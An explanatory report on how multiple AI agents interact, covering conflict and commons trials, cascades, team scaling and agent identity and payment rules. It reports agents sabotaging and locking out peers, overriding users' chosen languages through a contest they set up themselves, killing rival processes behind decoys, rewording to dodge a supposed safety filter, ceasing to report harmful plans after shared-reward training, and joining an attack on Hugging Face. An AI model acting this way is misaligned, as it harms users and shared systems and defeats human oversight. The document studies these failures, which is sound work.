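| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution, such as standing down | Three |
| Unsettled | None of these happens within four hours | – |

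Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled, with dozens of conflicts left unresolved. Anthropic says these older models failed because they were repeatedly unable to consider the other agents' goals, and so kept escalating in the name of their own instructions.

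Many truces were constructive. The agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, removed their harmful code, apologised in notes attached to their changes, and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had behaved badly.

However, Anthropic classifies runs by how they ended, so the 98 per cent includes some that were not peaceful throughout. With both Mythos models, some truces came only after an agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. On a server with real customers, the sabotage before the truce could have caused an outage. Anthropic also warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly.

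### The contest that two users lost

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled which language to use by comparing the application's performance in each and choosing the one that performed best. In one run, the Rust agent proposed this after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing whichever measure suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

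There is a good case that the contest resolved the conflict successfully. The three instructions were incompatible, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever the agents did. The contest stopped the sabotage and settled a conflict that was helping nobody, using a criterion every agent could check. Engineers sometimes choose between designs in the same way. The Rust agent's self-interest is not a decisive objection, since the other two agents could have proposed a different measure, such as readability.

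But none of the users had agreed to the contest. Suppose one of them chose Go because her whole team knows it. A Rust version that answers requests twice as fast is no use to her if nobody on the team can maintain it. The contest did not measure maintainability, and her agent had no authority to sacrifice it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog commentary on the trial, argues that better cooperation between agents makes this problem worse, because it can let them replace their users' goals more thoroughly. It recommends that someone other than the agents decide whether a task is complete.

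The objection seems stronger, because the agents could have ended the fight without choosing a language. They could have left the Python version running, kept the three new versions on separate branches, and shown users the test results and asked them to choose. Some of the other truces did include a request for human help. Waiting takes time, so letting agents decide makes more sense when delay would be harmful and the decision is easy to reverse. Rewriting a working program in a new language seems neither urgent nor easy to reverse.

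The truce rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the agents served their users, because a run in which the agents stopped and asked for help counts the same as one in which two of them abandoned their instructions.

### Fights over shared limits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a similar but unplanned fight. Anthropic had given agents mathematics problems, and a software fault sometimes started several of them in the same folder. They shared files, utilities and a rate limit, which caps how many requests a service accepts in a given time. Their instructions didn't conflict, since one agent could solve a problem without stopping another from solving it. Yet many of the agents shut down other agents' processes and used disguised names and decoys to protect their own.

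Some agents also wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning and stopping them when it found certain words, so they started using different words. This could not have helped, because the other agents were stopping them.

Anthropic found no other such incident in its monitoring of most internal use of the model, so it describes such incidents as very rare. The count may be low mainly because agents seldom share a folder by accident, in which case it would be little evidence of how they behave when they do.

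In another trial, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up small programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

It makes sense for one agent to ask often if a free place goes to whoever asks next. But if every agent asks 30 times a second, none has a better chance than if they all asked once a minute, and the requests use up bandwidth. Copies of one model make the problem worse because they are likely to find the same strategy. The result doesn't show how much useful work the extra requests prevented. If the system could only ever have run 117 jobs, those requests were wasted but didn't stop any jobs from running.

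Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but notes that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. The blog commentary recommends request limits and waiting times that the system enforces. For a queue, enforced limits look more dependable, because one agent that ignored a voluntary agreement could take most of the places.

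### The commons problem

The queue is a commons, a shared resource from which each user gains by taking more, although all of them lose if it runs out. Many experiments on how language models handle a commons use GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets out its rules in a simple form. The pool holds up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

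A two-round version is enough to show the problem. Suppose five agents start with a full pool and each takes either 10 or 20 units in the first round. In the second round, they divide whatever is then in the pool equally. The table shows one agent's total over both rounds.

| | The other four take 10 each | The other four take 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| This agent takes 10 | 30 | 14 |
| This agent takes 20 | 36 | 20 |

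If all five agents take 10 units in the first round, the remaining 50 double to 100 and each agent gets another 20 in the second. An agent that takes 10 extra units in the first round shrinks the second round's pool by 20, but its own share falls by only 4, so it ends up 6 units ahead whatever the others do. But if all five take 20, nothing remains for the second round, and each ends up with 20 units instead of 30.

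The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. In Anthropic's repeated version, the agents could communicate but still all defected, which sharply reduced their total rewards.

This failure is somewhat surprising for copies of one model. An agent that expects the others to choose exactly as it does is choosing between the 30 and the 20 in the table, so it should take less. Similarity could therefore have helped these agents cooperate. Repetition can also make cooperation worthwhile, as it does for sellers who hold their prices. But when agents know which round is last, nobody can respond to a betrayal in that round, and standard theory predicts that everyone will defect. Anthropic does not report the payoffs or whether the agents knew when the game would end, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to poor judgement.

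Retaliation also does more harm to others in a commons than in a market. If a seller answers a rival's price cut with its own, customers at least benefit. An agent that responds to overfishing by fishing more also hurts the agents that showed restraint, and it brings collapse closer. This is one reason researchers have added communication and binding rules to these simulations.

### What communication and rules changed

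GovSim normally includes a discussion period, in which the simulation announces every agent's harvest and the agents can negotiate. It can also give an agent a hint about what would happen to the resource if everyone took the same amount. In the example above, an agent about to take 20 units would learn that everyone taking 20 would empty the pool. The hint draws attention to the comparison between 30 and 20, which an agent looking only at its own gain may overlook. *Theory of Scene* removed both features to test coordination without them.

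The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also could not communicate. In this simulation, four agents played households that drew on a shared energy reserve, and each saw only its own meter readings and the state of the reserve. The paper describes the outcome as self-defeating over-appropriation, meaning that the agents took too much for their own good. But the prompt did not specify how much the reserve could sustainably provide or how long the simulation would last, so the agents may have overdrawn only because they lacked this information.

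According to *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), being able to talk may not be enough. The paper describes a simulation based on Fishbanks, a teaching game in which companies share an ocean and decide how many boats to send out. Human teams usually destroy the fish population within five or six rounds. In the simulation, six identical agents, each trying to maximise its own catch, played for 35 rounds under two arrangements.

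In one arrangement, the agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. Most eventually fished less, but not at the same time, so one agent's restraint left more fish for another to catch. In the other, each agent also said how its behaviour would change if conditions changed, such as fishing cautiously if others did. Software called the Ripple Effect Protocol combined these statements and passed the result to each agent before its next decision.

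Both groups overfished at first and reduced the fish population from about 2,500 to under 200. The population then stayed at 29 with the simpler arrangement but recovered to 701 with the protocol. The agents using the protocol caught 30 per cent more fish and made 74 per cent more profit ($44,100 compared with $25,324).

Chopra belongs to the group that developed the protocol, and the published figures do not show how much results varied between runs. The two arrangements also differed in more than one way, so the agents' conditional statements might have worked as well without the software that combined them. A third group using the statements without the software could have tested this. The protocol also did not prevent the initial crash, which an enforced catch limit could have prevented.

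*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents create such limits themselves. Five agents manage a simulated fishery. After each harvest they discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The software checks that proposed rules are valid and, in later rounds, enforces any that pass the vote. A limit of 10 units would remove the bottom row of the payoff table because no agent could take 20, whereas an agent that had only promised to take 10 could still take 20.

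Enforced rules do not resolve every conflict. In one version of the simulation, the fishery can only just support all five agents, and in another it cannot support them all through fishing alone. The agents then have to decide who goes without, and if a majority can pass a rule, three agents could vote to let the other two starve.

### How far copies can stand in for strangers

Anthropic's migration trial used the same model for all three agents, so a mixed group's behaviour is hard to predict. A truce needs all three agents to agree, whereas a single agent can win by force. If each agent independently accepted a truce 99 per cent of the time, all three would accept in 97 per cent of runs. Replacing one with an agent that accepts only 30 per cent of the time would lower that rate to 29 per cent. The real effect could be smaller, because an aggressive agent might calm down when the other two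 explain themselves and apologise. Running Mythos 5 alongside Sonnet 4.6 would be a simple way to test this.

Copies may also agree more easily, since they tend to propose the same solutions and find the same arguments convincing. But Anderson argues from the attack on Hugging Face that when one copy begins to misbehave in a given situation, others are likely to follow.

Each agent in the trial had administrator rights on the shared server, which made lockouts possible. As noted in the blog commentary, contradictory tasks and such extensive rights rarely occur together in normal use. They could at a small company where three developers share a server. Agents from separate firms would seldom be able to lock each other out, but they could still compete for delivery slots or a supplier's last stock, so the job queue is probably a better model for them.

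Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the migration trial, but it does not describe those cases or say how common they are. The 98 per cent truce rate may not carry over to other settings. The agents that fought over a shared folder also ran on Mythos 5, and Anthropic does not report a truce between them.

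## What changes as the number of agents grows

The server conflict at Anthropic involved three agents, and the company's largest coding swarms had 80. A mathematics project at OpenAI used about 10,000. The number of agents alone is a poor guide to how a group will behave, because "scale" can mean four different things.

| What grows | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | A firm runs 1,000 agents instead of 10 | More work and knowledge, and more places for an error to start |
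| Contacts per agent | Each agent reads 30 others' messages instead of 20 | A message can spread further |
| Speed of exchange | Agents check for messages every minute instead of every day | The same spread takes less time, so people have less time to step in |
| Agents' share of a system | Agents make 80 per cent of the changes instead of 40 | Fewer exchanges involve a person, and agents' habits can become the norm |

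A firm can run more agents without having them interact. If each of its 1,000 agents answers a different customer and never sees the others' work, they remain 1,000 separate agents. Lee and colleagues make this point about commercial chatbots, which serve billions of people but don't influence one another over time.

### Pairs and cascades

A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents have 45 and 1,000 have 499,500, so a hundredfold increase in agents gives 11,100 times as many pairs. Most of these pairs may never interact. If each of the 1,000 agents has 20 contacts, only 10,000 pairs interact, or about 2 per cent.

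How far a cascade spreads depends on the average number of further agents to which each agent passes it. Call this number *R*. It equals an agent's contacts multiplied by the chance of passing the cascade to each one. Suppose an agent that believes a false claim has a 0.04 chance of convincing each contact. With 20 contacts, *R* is 0.8. The first agent convinces 0.8 others on average, those convince 0.64 more, and the total, including the first agent, is

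1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

With 30 contacts, *R* is 1.2, and each round is on average larger than the one before. Even then, about two thirds of cascades die out early by chance. The rest slow down as they run out of agents that haven't heard the claim, and reach roughly 31 per cent of a large population that mixes at random.

The formula for *R* does not include the number of agents. In a population of a million with 20 contacts each, a cascade still reaches five agents on average. More agents will start more cascades, but the affected share of the population stays the same. *R* does grow with the population when each agent's contacts do, as happens if everyone reads one message board. With the same 0.04 chance per contact, *R* exceeds 1 once the board has more than 26 agents.

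### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts, that these contacts haven't heard the claim before, and that each decides independently. Clustering makes the second assumption false. If 10 of an agent's 30 contacts have already heard the claim from a mutual contact, only 20 remain and *R* falls from 1.2 to 0.8. But clustering can also help a claim spread when an agent must hear it from two sources before believing it, because that is more likely to happen in a close-knit group.

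Cascades are more likely when some agents have many more contacts than others. Suppose 95 per cent of agents have 10 contacts and 5 per cent have 210, so the average is still 20. A well-connected agent is far more likely to receive a message than an ordinary one, so the average agent a message reaches has 115 contacts. This raises *R* from 0.8 to about 4.6.

Copies of one model also don't decide independently. If every copy accepts the same 4 per cent of false claims and rejects the rest, the average chance of accepting a false claim is still 0.04, but each claim in that 4 per cent would reach every agent connected to the first.

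A check that stops half of all false messages lowers *R* from 1.2 to 0.6 and the average total to 2.5 agents. Stopping slightly more than one in six is enough to bring *R* below 1. A checker that runs on the same model as the senders may stop far fewer of them.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found some support for central checks in tests at Google and MIT. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. Agents that work separately cannot pass errors to each other, so the larger factor presumably reflects mistakes that survived into the final result. The comparison is evidence that checking helps, but it doesn't measure how errors cascade from one agent to another.

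If agents exchange messages faster and nothing else changes, *R* stays the same, but each round takes less time. A cascade with an *R* of 1.2 reaches, on average, about 1,000 new agents in its 38th round. That takes 38 days if agents read messages daily and 38 minutes if they read them every minute. Someone who checks the logs once an hour could stop the slow cascade but might not see the fast one until it was over.

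The share of agents matters if people are less likely than agents to pass a claim on. If people never pass it on, an agent whose 30 contacts are half people and half agents has an *R* of 0.6. *R* exceeds 1 only when more than 25 of the 30 contacts are agents.

A growing share of agents can also change what a group agrees on, and the change is not always gradual. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a staged trial in which people and agents repeatedly described things to each other in random pairs until they settled on common descriptions. A few agents helped the group agree on people's descriptions. A moderate share disrupted agreement, and a high share restored it, but around the agents' descriptions, which were more abstract than the comparisons with real objects that people preferred. People at first resisted wording from partners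 they took to be AI, but gradually accepted it.

### Guessing a flag from a fragment

Group size has been easiest to study in simulations. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a simulation from Harvard and NTT Research, each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag and has to name the country. Some pieces identify the country, some fit several countries, and some suggest the wrong one. Agents then talk in random pairs.

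With agents running on GPT-4o, accuracy was highest in groups of 16. Small groups often agreed on the wrong country. Larger groups did so less often, but they increasingly split, typically between the right country and a plausible alternative. In one game, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 correctly agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

Some illustrative numbers show how this can happen. Suppose 20 per cent of pieces clearly show France and 3 per cent clearly suggest Peru.

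| Agents | Chance that at least one has a clear clue to France | Chance that at least one has a clear clue to Peru |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 11% |
| 16 | 97% | 39% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 86% |

Agents with a clear clue rarely change their minds, so in a large group both camps have members who keep repeating their case to the undecided. Pavlova and Tanaka point out that this explains the split but not the fall in accuracy, because the camp with more evidence should still be larger. To reproduce the fall, they had to account for how evidence varied between games and assume that undecided agents accept the true answer more readily than the false one. They chose the strength of this preference to match the trends in their data, so the match is only weak evidence that the preference exists.

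The agents' limited memory may also contribute to the peak at 16. Each agent remembered at most eight messages, which is plenty in a group of four but a small sample in a group of 64. Giving agents in larger groups more memory would show whether the peak moves.

Corrections also had less effect in larger groups. When the researchers gave an eighth of the agents a piece that clearly showed the answer, accuracy improved by 40 per cent in groups of eight but by only about 17 per cent in groups of 128. But Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split group can be less dangerous than one that is unanimously wrong, because some of its agents still have the right answer. They also warn against applying results from this toy model directly to deployed agents.

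### One large team or several small ones

How much a team of agents helps on practical tasks depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total computing budget. Compared with a single agent, teams performed up to 80.8 per cent better in financial analysis, where agents can study different documents at the same time, and up to 70 per cent worse in planning, where each step depends on the one before. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already solved more than about 45 per cent of a task.

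Because the budget was fixed, each agent in a team had less computing to use, so the result shows how best to divide a given amount of computing, not what happens when someone pays for more agents. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) allowed spending to rise and found that teams with about four or five workers beat single agents but cost more and took longer. *MECoBench* (2026) also fixed the budget and found that performance in simulated physical environments rose and then fell as teams grew from one agent to five.

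*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a staged trial of much larger teams. Agents spent 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up code or writing formal proofs, and an automatic scorer graded each attempt. The researchers ran single teams of up to 100 agents on four of the tasks, and on all four the score was lower with 100 agents than with 64. If the extra agents had made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 16 times. Ten separate teams of ten, with only the best result counted, beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent.

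The advantage of several teams comes partly from having results to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts scores *μ* + *a*σ on average, where *a* is about 1.5 for 10 attempts and 2.5 for 100. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula therefore predicts:

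- best of 100 single agents: 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8 ≈ 82
- best of 10 teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5 ≈ 92

One team of 100 produces a single result, so it has to be better on average to compete with the best result from several smaller teams. On this task two teams of 50 did best, while teams of ten did best on the other three. Choosing between teams' results also requires a reliable scorer, because otherwise nobody knows which one to keep, and more attempts include more mistakes that look convincing.

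Wang and colleagues found that having one agent assign the work lowered a team's score, while Kim and colleagues found that central coordination limited errors. The scorer may explain this difference too, since agents that can check their own work have less need for a manager to check it.

### The cost of keeping in touch

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time agents spend coordinating in a simulated company where a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. Coordination took 12 per cent of working time with one specialist and 30 per cent with eight.

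If every agent talks to every other, and each link takes a fraction *c* of an agent's time, each agent spends a share *c*(*n* − 1) of its time coordinating. If agents talk only to their managers and subordinates, the average share is 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Both formulas give *c* for two agents, so *c* is the share of time two agents spend coordinating, about 12 per cent. For nine agents, the formulas give 96 per cent and 21 per cent. The measured share of 30 per cent is much closer to the hierarchy's figure. The hierarchy's share never exceeds 24 per cent, but ten agents that all talk to each other would have no time left for work. A large group can therefore function only if most pairs do not communicate.

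Lines of code grew more slowly than the number of specialists, in proportion to that number raised to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. Part of this gap is an artefact of leaving the chief executive out of the count, and more code is not necessarily better. The power was 0.66 on tasks with many possible solutions and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification, which suggests that extra agents interfere with each other less when they can try different approaches.

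The company's main advantage was speed. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole company achieved about four fifths of the company's improvement, but the researchers estimated that it took about three times as long.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

Agreeing on something is a different problem from doing it well. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, simulated groups that had to choose between two options with nothing to favour either. One agent at a time saw everyone's current choice and chose again. Its chance of picking an option was

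P = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where *m* is the option's lead, the share of agents for it minus the share against, and *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent favour option A, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 1, the next agent picks A with a probability of 60 per cent, and the lead does not grow. If *β* is 3, the probability is 77 per cent and the majority grows quickly.

For most models, *β* fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. These are old models. The researchers also ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size, so the result shows that a thousand agents can agree, but not how reliably they do.

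*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that perception causes the limit. A model can recognise a 75% majority in a list of any length, but has more trouble noticing a slight majority in a long list than in a short one. But De Marzo and colleagues found that models counted about equally well in long and short lists, and attributed the decline to the social setting of the task. If perception is the cause, giving agents the totals instead of the list should remove the limit.

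Each agent in this simulation saw all the others, so its contacts grew with the group. In a real population of a million, an agent would see only a small part of it, and different parts could settle on different answers. Agreement also doesn't show that the agents were right, since neither option was better.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest reported project is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group with roughly 10,000 agents working at once proved that it can, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Converting the proof into a form that a computer can check took another 17 hours.

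The agents exchanged few messages for a group of their size. Those working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each (three an hour) if they all belonged to the successful group of about 10,000. Even if every message had gone to a new partner, only about 5 per cent of the 50 million possible pairs would have been in contact. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they spent most of their effort on their own work.

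People organised much of the project. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after about 100 of them had solved a related problem, and switched to a better model partway through. They also used software to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents worked more like several teams exchanging results than like one crowd of 10,000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

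It is unclear whether the project needed so many agents. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that it did, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tested this because of the cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put that cost in the "millions of dollars". Brown credited less than 10 per cent of the result to the use of many agents and most of the rest to the new model.

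Understanding AI cites an estimate by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord for groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the effective amount of work grows as a power of the number of agents, Ord puts the exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. A hundred times as many agents would then do 10 to 25 times as much work. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. A hundred agents were well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time.

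However, a group of agents may sometimes achieve what one agent cannot. The newsletter describes a study by Microsoft Research and Berkeley in which groups scored higher than single agents that had ample time. It also describes one task that only a group finished. Both views could be right, because one agent may be unable to keep track of a long task, while adding a thousandth agent may still achieve little.

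### Training agents together

Earlier models learned to solve problems alone, and Brown says messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them ways to exchange messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Better cooperation could change the point at which adding agents stops helping, so limits measured with older models may not apply to newer ones.

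Training agents on a shared reward could also change how they treat people outside the group. Zarov and colleagues trained all the agents in their simulated company this way, then tested the model in three invented situations with something to report. The agents almost always refused to do harm themselves, but they became less likely to report it. In a test of whether they would take control from a human committee, an agent alerted the committee or an independent inspector in 100 per cent of runs early in training, but later in at most 7 per cent. When other agents planned a cyberattack, reports to the people in charge fell from 77 per cent of runs to none. In the third test, about a doctored safety report, reporting fell but later recovered.

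The researchers suggest that agents reported problems less often because training never rewarded them for it. They did not train a comparable model on its own, so it is unclear whether the shared reward caused the change. They plan to test their explanation by rewarding some groups for reporting problems.

Agents can also coordinate without anyone planning it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments worked together, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

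### The flash crash

Large populations of simpler programs have interacted for decades. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. A joint report by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

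Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The selling program aimed to sell a fixed share of trading volume, so this activity could make it sell faster even if nobody new wanted to buy. With a 9 per cent target, a program sells 900 contracts a minute when trading is at 10,000 a minute, and 1,800 when it reaches 20,000. An automatic five-second pause on the exchange stopped the fall, and prices began to recover.

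The same feedback can occur among AI agents. An agent that treats the number of posts on a subject as a sign of its importance could write more because other agents are writing more. A pause would be useful here too, but few places where agents interact have anything that can stop everyone at once, as an exchange can. If one website shut out agents that work across many sites, they could continue on the others.

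AI agents are less like trading programs in speed and simplicity. A language model takes seconds or minutes per step, so a five-second pause would hardly affect it. Lee and colleagues also note that trading programs rigidly follow strategies that people wrote in advance. An AI agent could notice a problem and stop, but it could also invent an untested response.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

Wikipedia's bots, which do routine work such as fixing links and removing vandalism, are a slower example. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017) found that over ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia undid each other's edits an average of 105 times per bot, compared with three times per human editor. Some of these exchanges went on for years.

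Geiger and Halfaker examined the same kind of edits later in 2017 and found that most were not conflicts. For example, when people renamed an article, one bot would update a link that another had correctly added. The number of times agents undo each other's work is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reasons. This applies to coding agents too, since replacing an outdated line is ordinary maintenance.

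Wikipedia also shows how people can keep automation manageable. Its editors approve bots for particular tasks and can block them, and many disputed links between languages disappeared from articles once a central database stored them. But approving an agent in advance is harder when it can edit anything its owner asks for than when it has a narrow task like a bot's, and the owner may not disclose that an agent is doing the editing.

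### Competing expectations

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues expect interaction to cause failures that tests of single agents miss. They list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including network effects, destabilising dynamics and selection pressures. Network effects correspond most closely to the number of contacts between agents, and destabilising dynamics to the kind of feedback seen in the flash crash.

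Researchers at Google DeepMind focus more on how to design such populations. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether people build them deliberately or they arise on their own, and by how closely they are connected to the human economy. They expect current trends to produce a large, unplanned agent economy that is closely connected to the human one, so a failure among agents could spread to people. By mid-2026, DeepMind researchers were studying what might happen when millions of agents interact, and had called for simulations before release and ways to monitor whole populations (Exame, 2026).

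Others expect smaller effects because agents will differ from one another, compete, and need human approval. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that today's agents often work poorly as a team. Ignoring other agents makes an agent less useful to a team, but it also stops a cascade from spreading.

Variety among models is the least certain of these brakes. Models from different companies share many errors, and mixing models did not reliably lower prices in simulated markets. In the Flag Game, though, mixed teams of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. Competition gives agents a reason to doubt their rivals' claims, but it also led to matched prices and flooded queues in Anthropic's trials.

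Human approval is more dependable where nothing can happen without it, but the amount people can review does not grow with the number of agents. A maintainer who can read 50 changes a day can check everything from ten agents that each produce five a day, but only 5 per cent of what 200 such agents write. The other 95 per cent either waits, which limits what the extra agents can achieve, or goes through without a person reading it.

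## Identity, payment and liability rules for agents that meet

When agents do more than people can review, other safeguards have to replace human review. Banks and shops have long been able to deal with strangers they cannot watch because they can identify those strangers, remember how they behaved, pay them, sue them and slow them down.

Most ways of identifying people and holding them liable fail for an agent that its owner can copy, or restart without its memory. Two copies with the same password look identical to a shop, and if the shop slows down one agent, the owner can start fifty more. An agent with a bad record can return the next day under a new name. Paying an agent is easy, since software can operate a wallet, but the agent has no money of its own to lose in court. The usual answer is to tie each agent to a person or company with a lasting name and assets.

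### One order, step by step

Suppose a café owner tells an agent to buy a coffee grinder for at most $600, and a supplier's sales agent handles the order.

The café's agent first has to find the supplier's agent. The Agent2Agent protocol supports this with Agent Cards, files that describe what an agent can do and how to connect to it. Google announced the protocol in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June, by which time more than 100 technology companies had announced support. The supplier writes its own card, so a promise of next-day delivery on it is only the supplier's claim. To check it, the café's agent would need a record of past orders, which the card doesn't contain.

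Next, each agent has to show whom it represents. Agent2Agent supports the same login technology as ordinary websites, so the café's agent can confirm that it has reached the supplier's server. The supplier may find it harder to confirm that the agent acts for the café. Some agents log in with their user's password. As The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains, a bank's systems cannot distinguish such an agent from the customer and keep no separate record of the agent's actions.

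Amazon requires agents to include identifying text in their requests to its site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. This works only with agents that comply, since any program can leave the text out. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

The supplier also needs to know what the café's agent may buy. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent creates a signed record of what the customer authorised, such as a maximum price. Others can compare this record with the order if their systems can read it. A retailer or wallet can also cap an agent's spending, but the cap should apply to the customer's whole account, because ten copies of the café's agent with a cap of $600 each could spend $6,000. Neither a cap nor a signed record covers requirements the owner never stated. If she needs a quiet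 grinder but didn't say so, the agent is still authorised to buy a loud one for $550.

The two agents then agree on a price. Agent2Agent can carry their messages, but it doesn't specify whether "$550" includes tax. It also lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal workings, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder to find out later how each agent understood the price. Final terms signed by both sides would help. Xataka's *Amazon está negociando con Meta abrirle la puerta a Muse* reports that Meta is preparing a standard with Shopify and Walmart for how customers' agents talk to shops' agents.

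Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token issued for a particular agent, so the owner should be able to cut off the agent without cancelling her card. Bank transfers are harder to delegate. JPMorgan Chase lets agents read balances through intermediaries such as Plaid but does not let them send money or pay bills, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). If the café banks with JPMorgan Chase and the supplier wants a transfer, a person has to make it.

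When a purchase goes wrong, the agent's role hardly matters if the grinder is faulty, but it matters much more if the agent paid $900. The signed record would show that the agent exceeded its limit, but not whether the café, the supplier or the company behind the agent should bear the loss. Private cover fills part of this gap. Meta's agent, Muse, comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss and some other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. There seems to be no common procedure for deciding which of two agents caused a misunderstanding.

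### Amazon shuts out shopping agents

Some companies have responded to these gaps by blocking outside agents. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026, twelve days after its release, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers who use Muse see pop-ups saying that it violates Amazon's terms.

Amazon complained that Muse, Meta's AI shopper, did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that, according to Meta, Muse can use passwords without seeing them and asks users to confirm sensitive actions. A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online. That check will be weaker if both agents run on the same model.

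Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon, but stays during the appeal prevented the order from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order on 4 August. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, this was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

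The court decided the appeal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits people from accessing computers without permission. It found that Comet's agent is a tool, and that the customer who uses it, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. On 10 September it rejected a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling does not give agents a general right of entry. The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for its agent's actions, and the case continues in the lower court. Amazon can still set terms for its customers, and it blocked Muse by technical means after the ruling.

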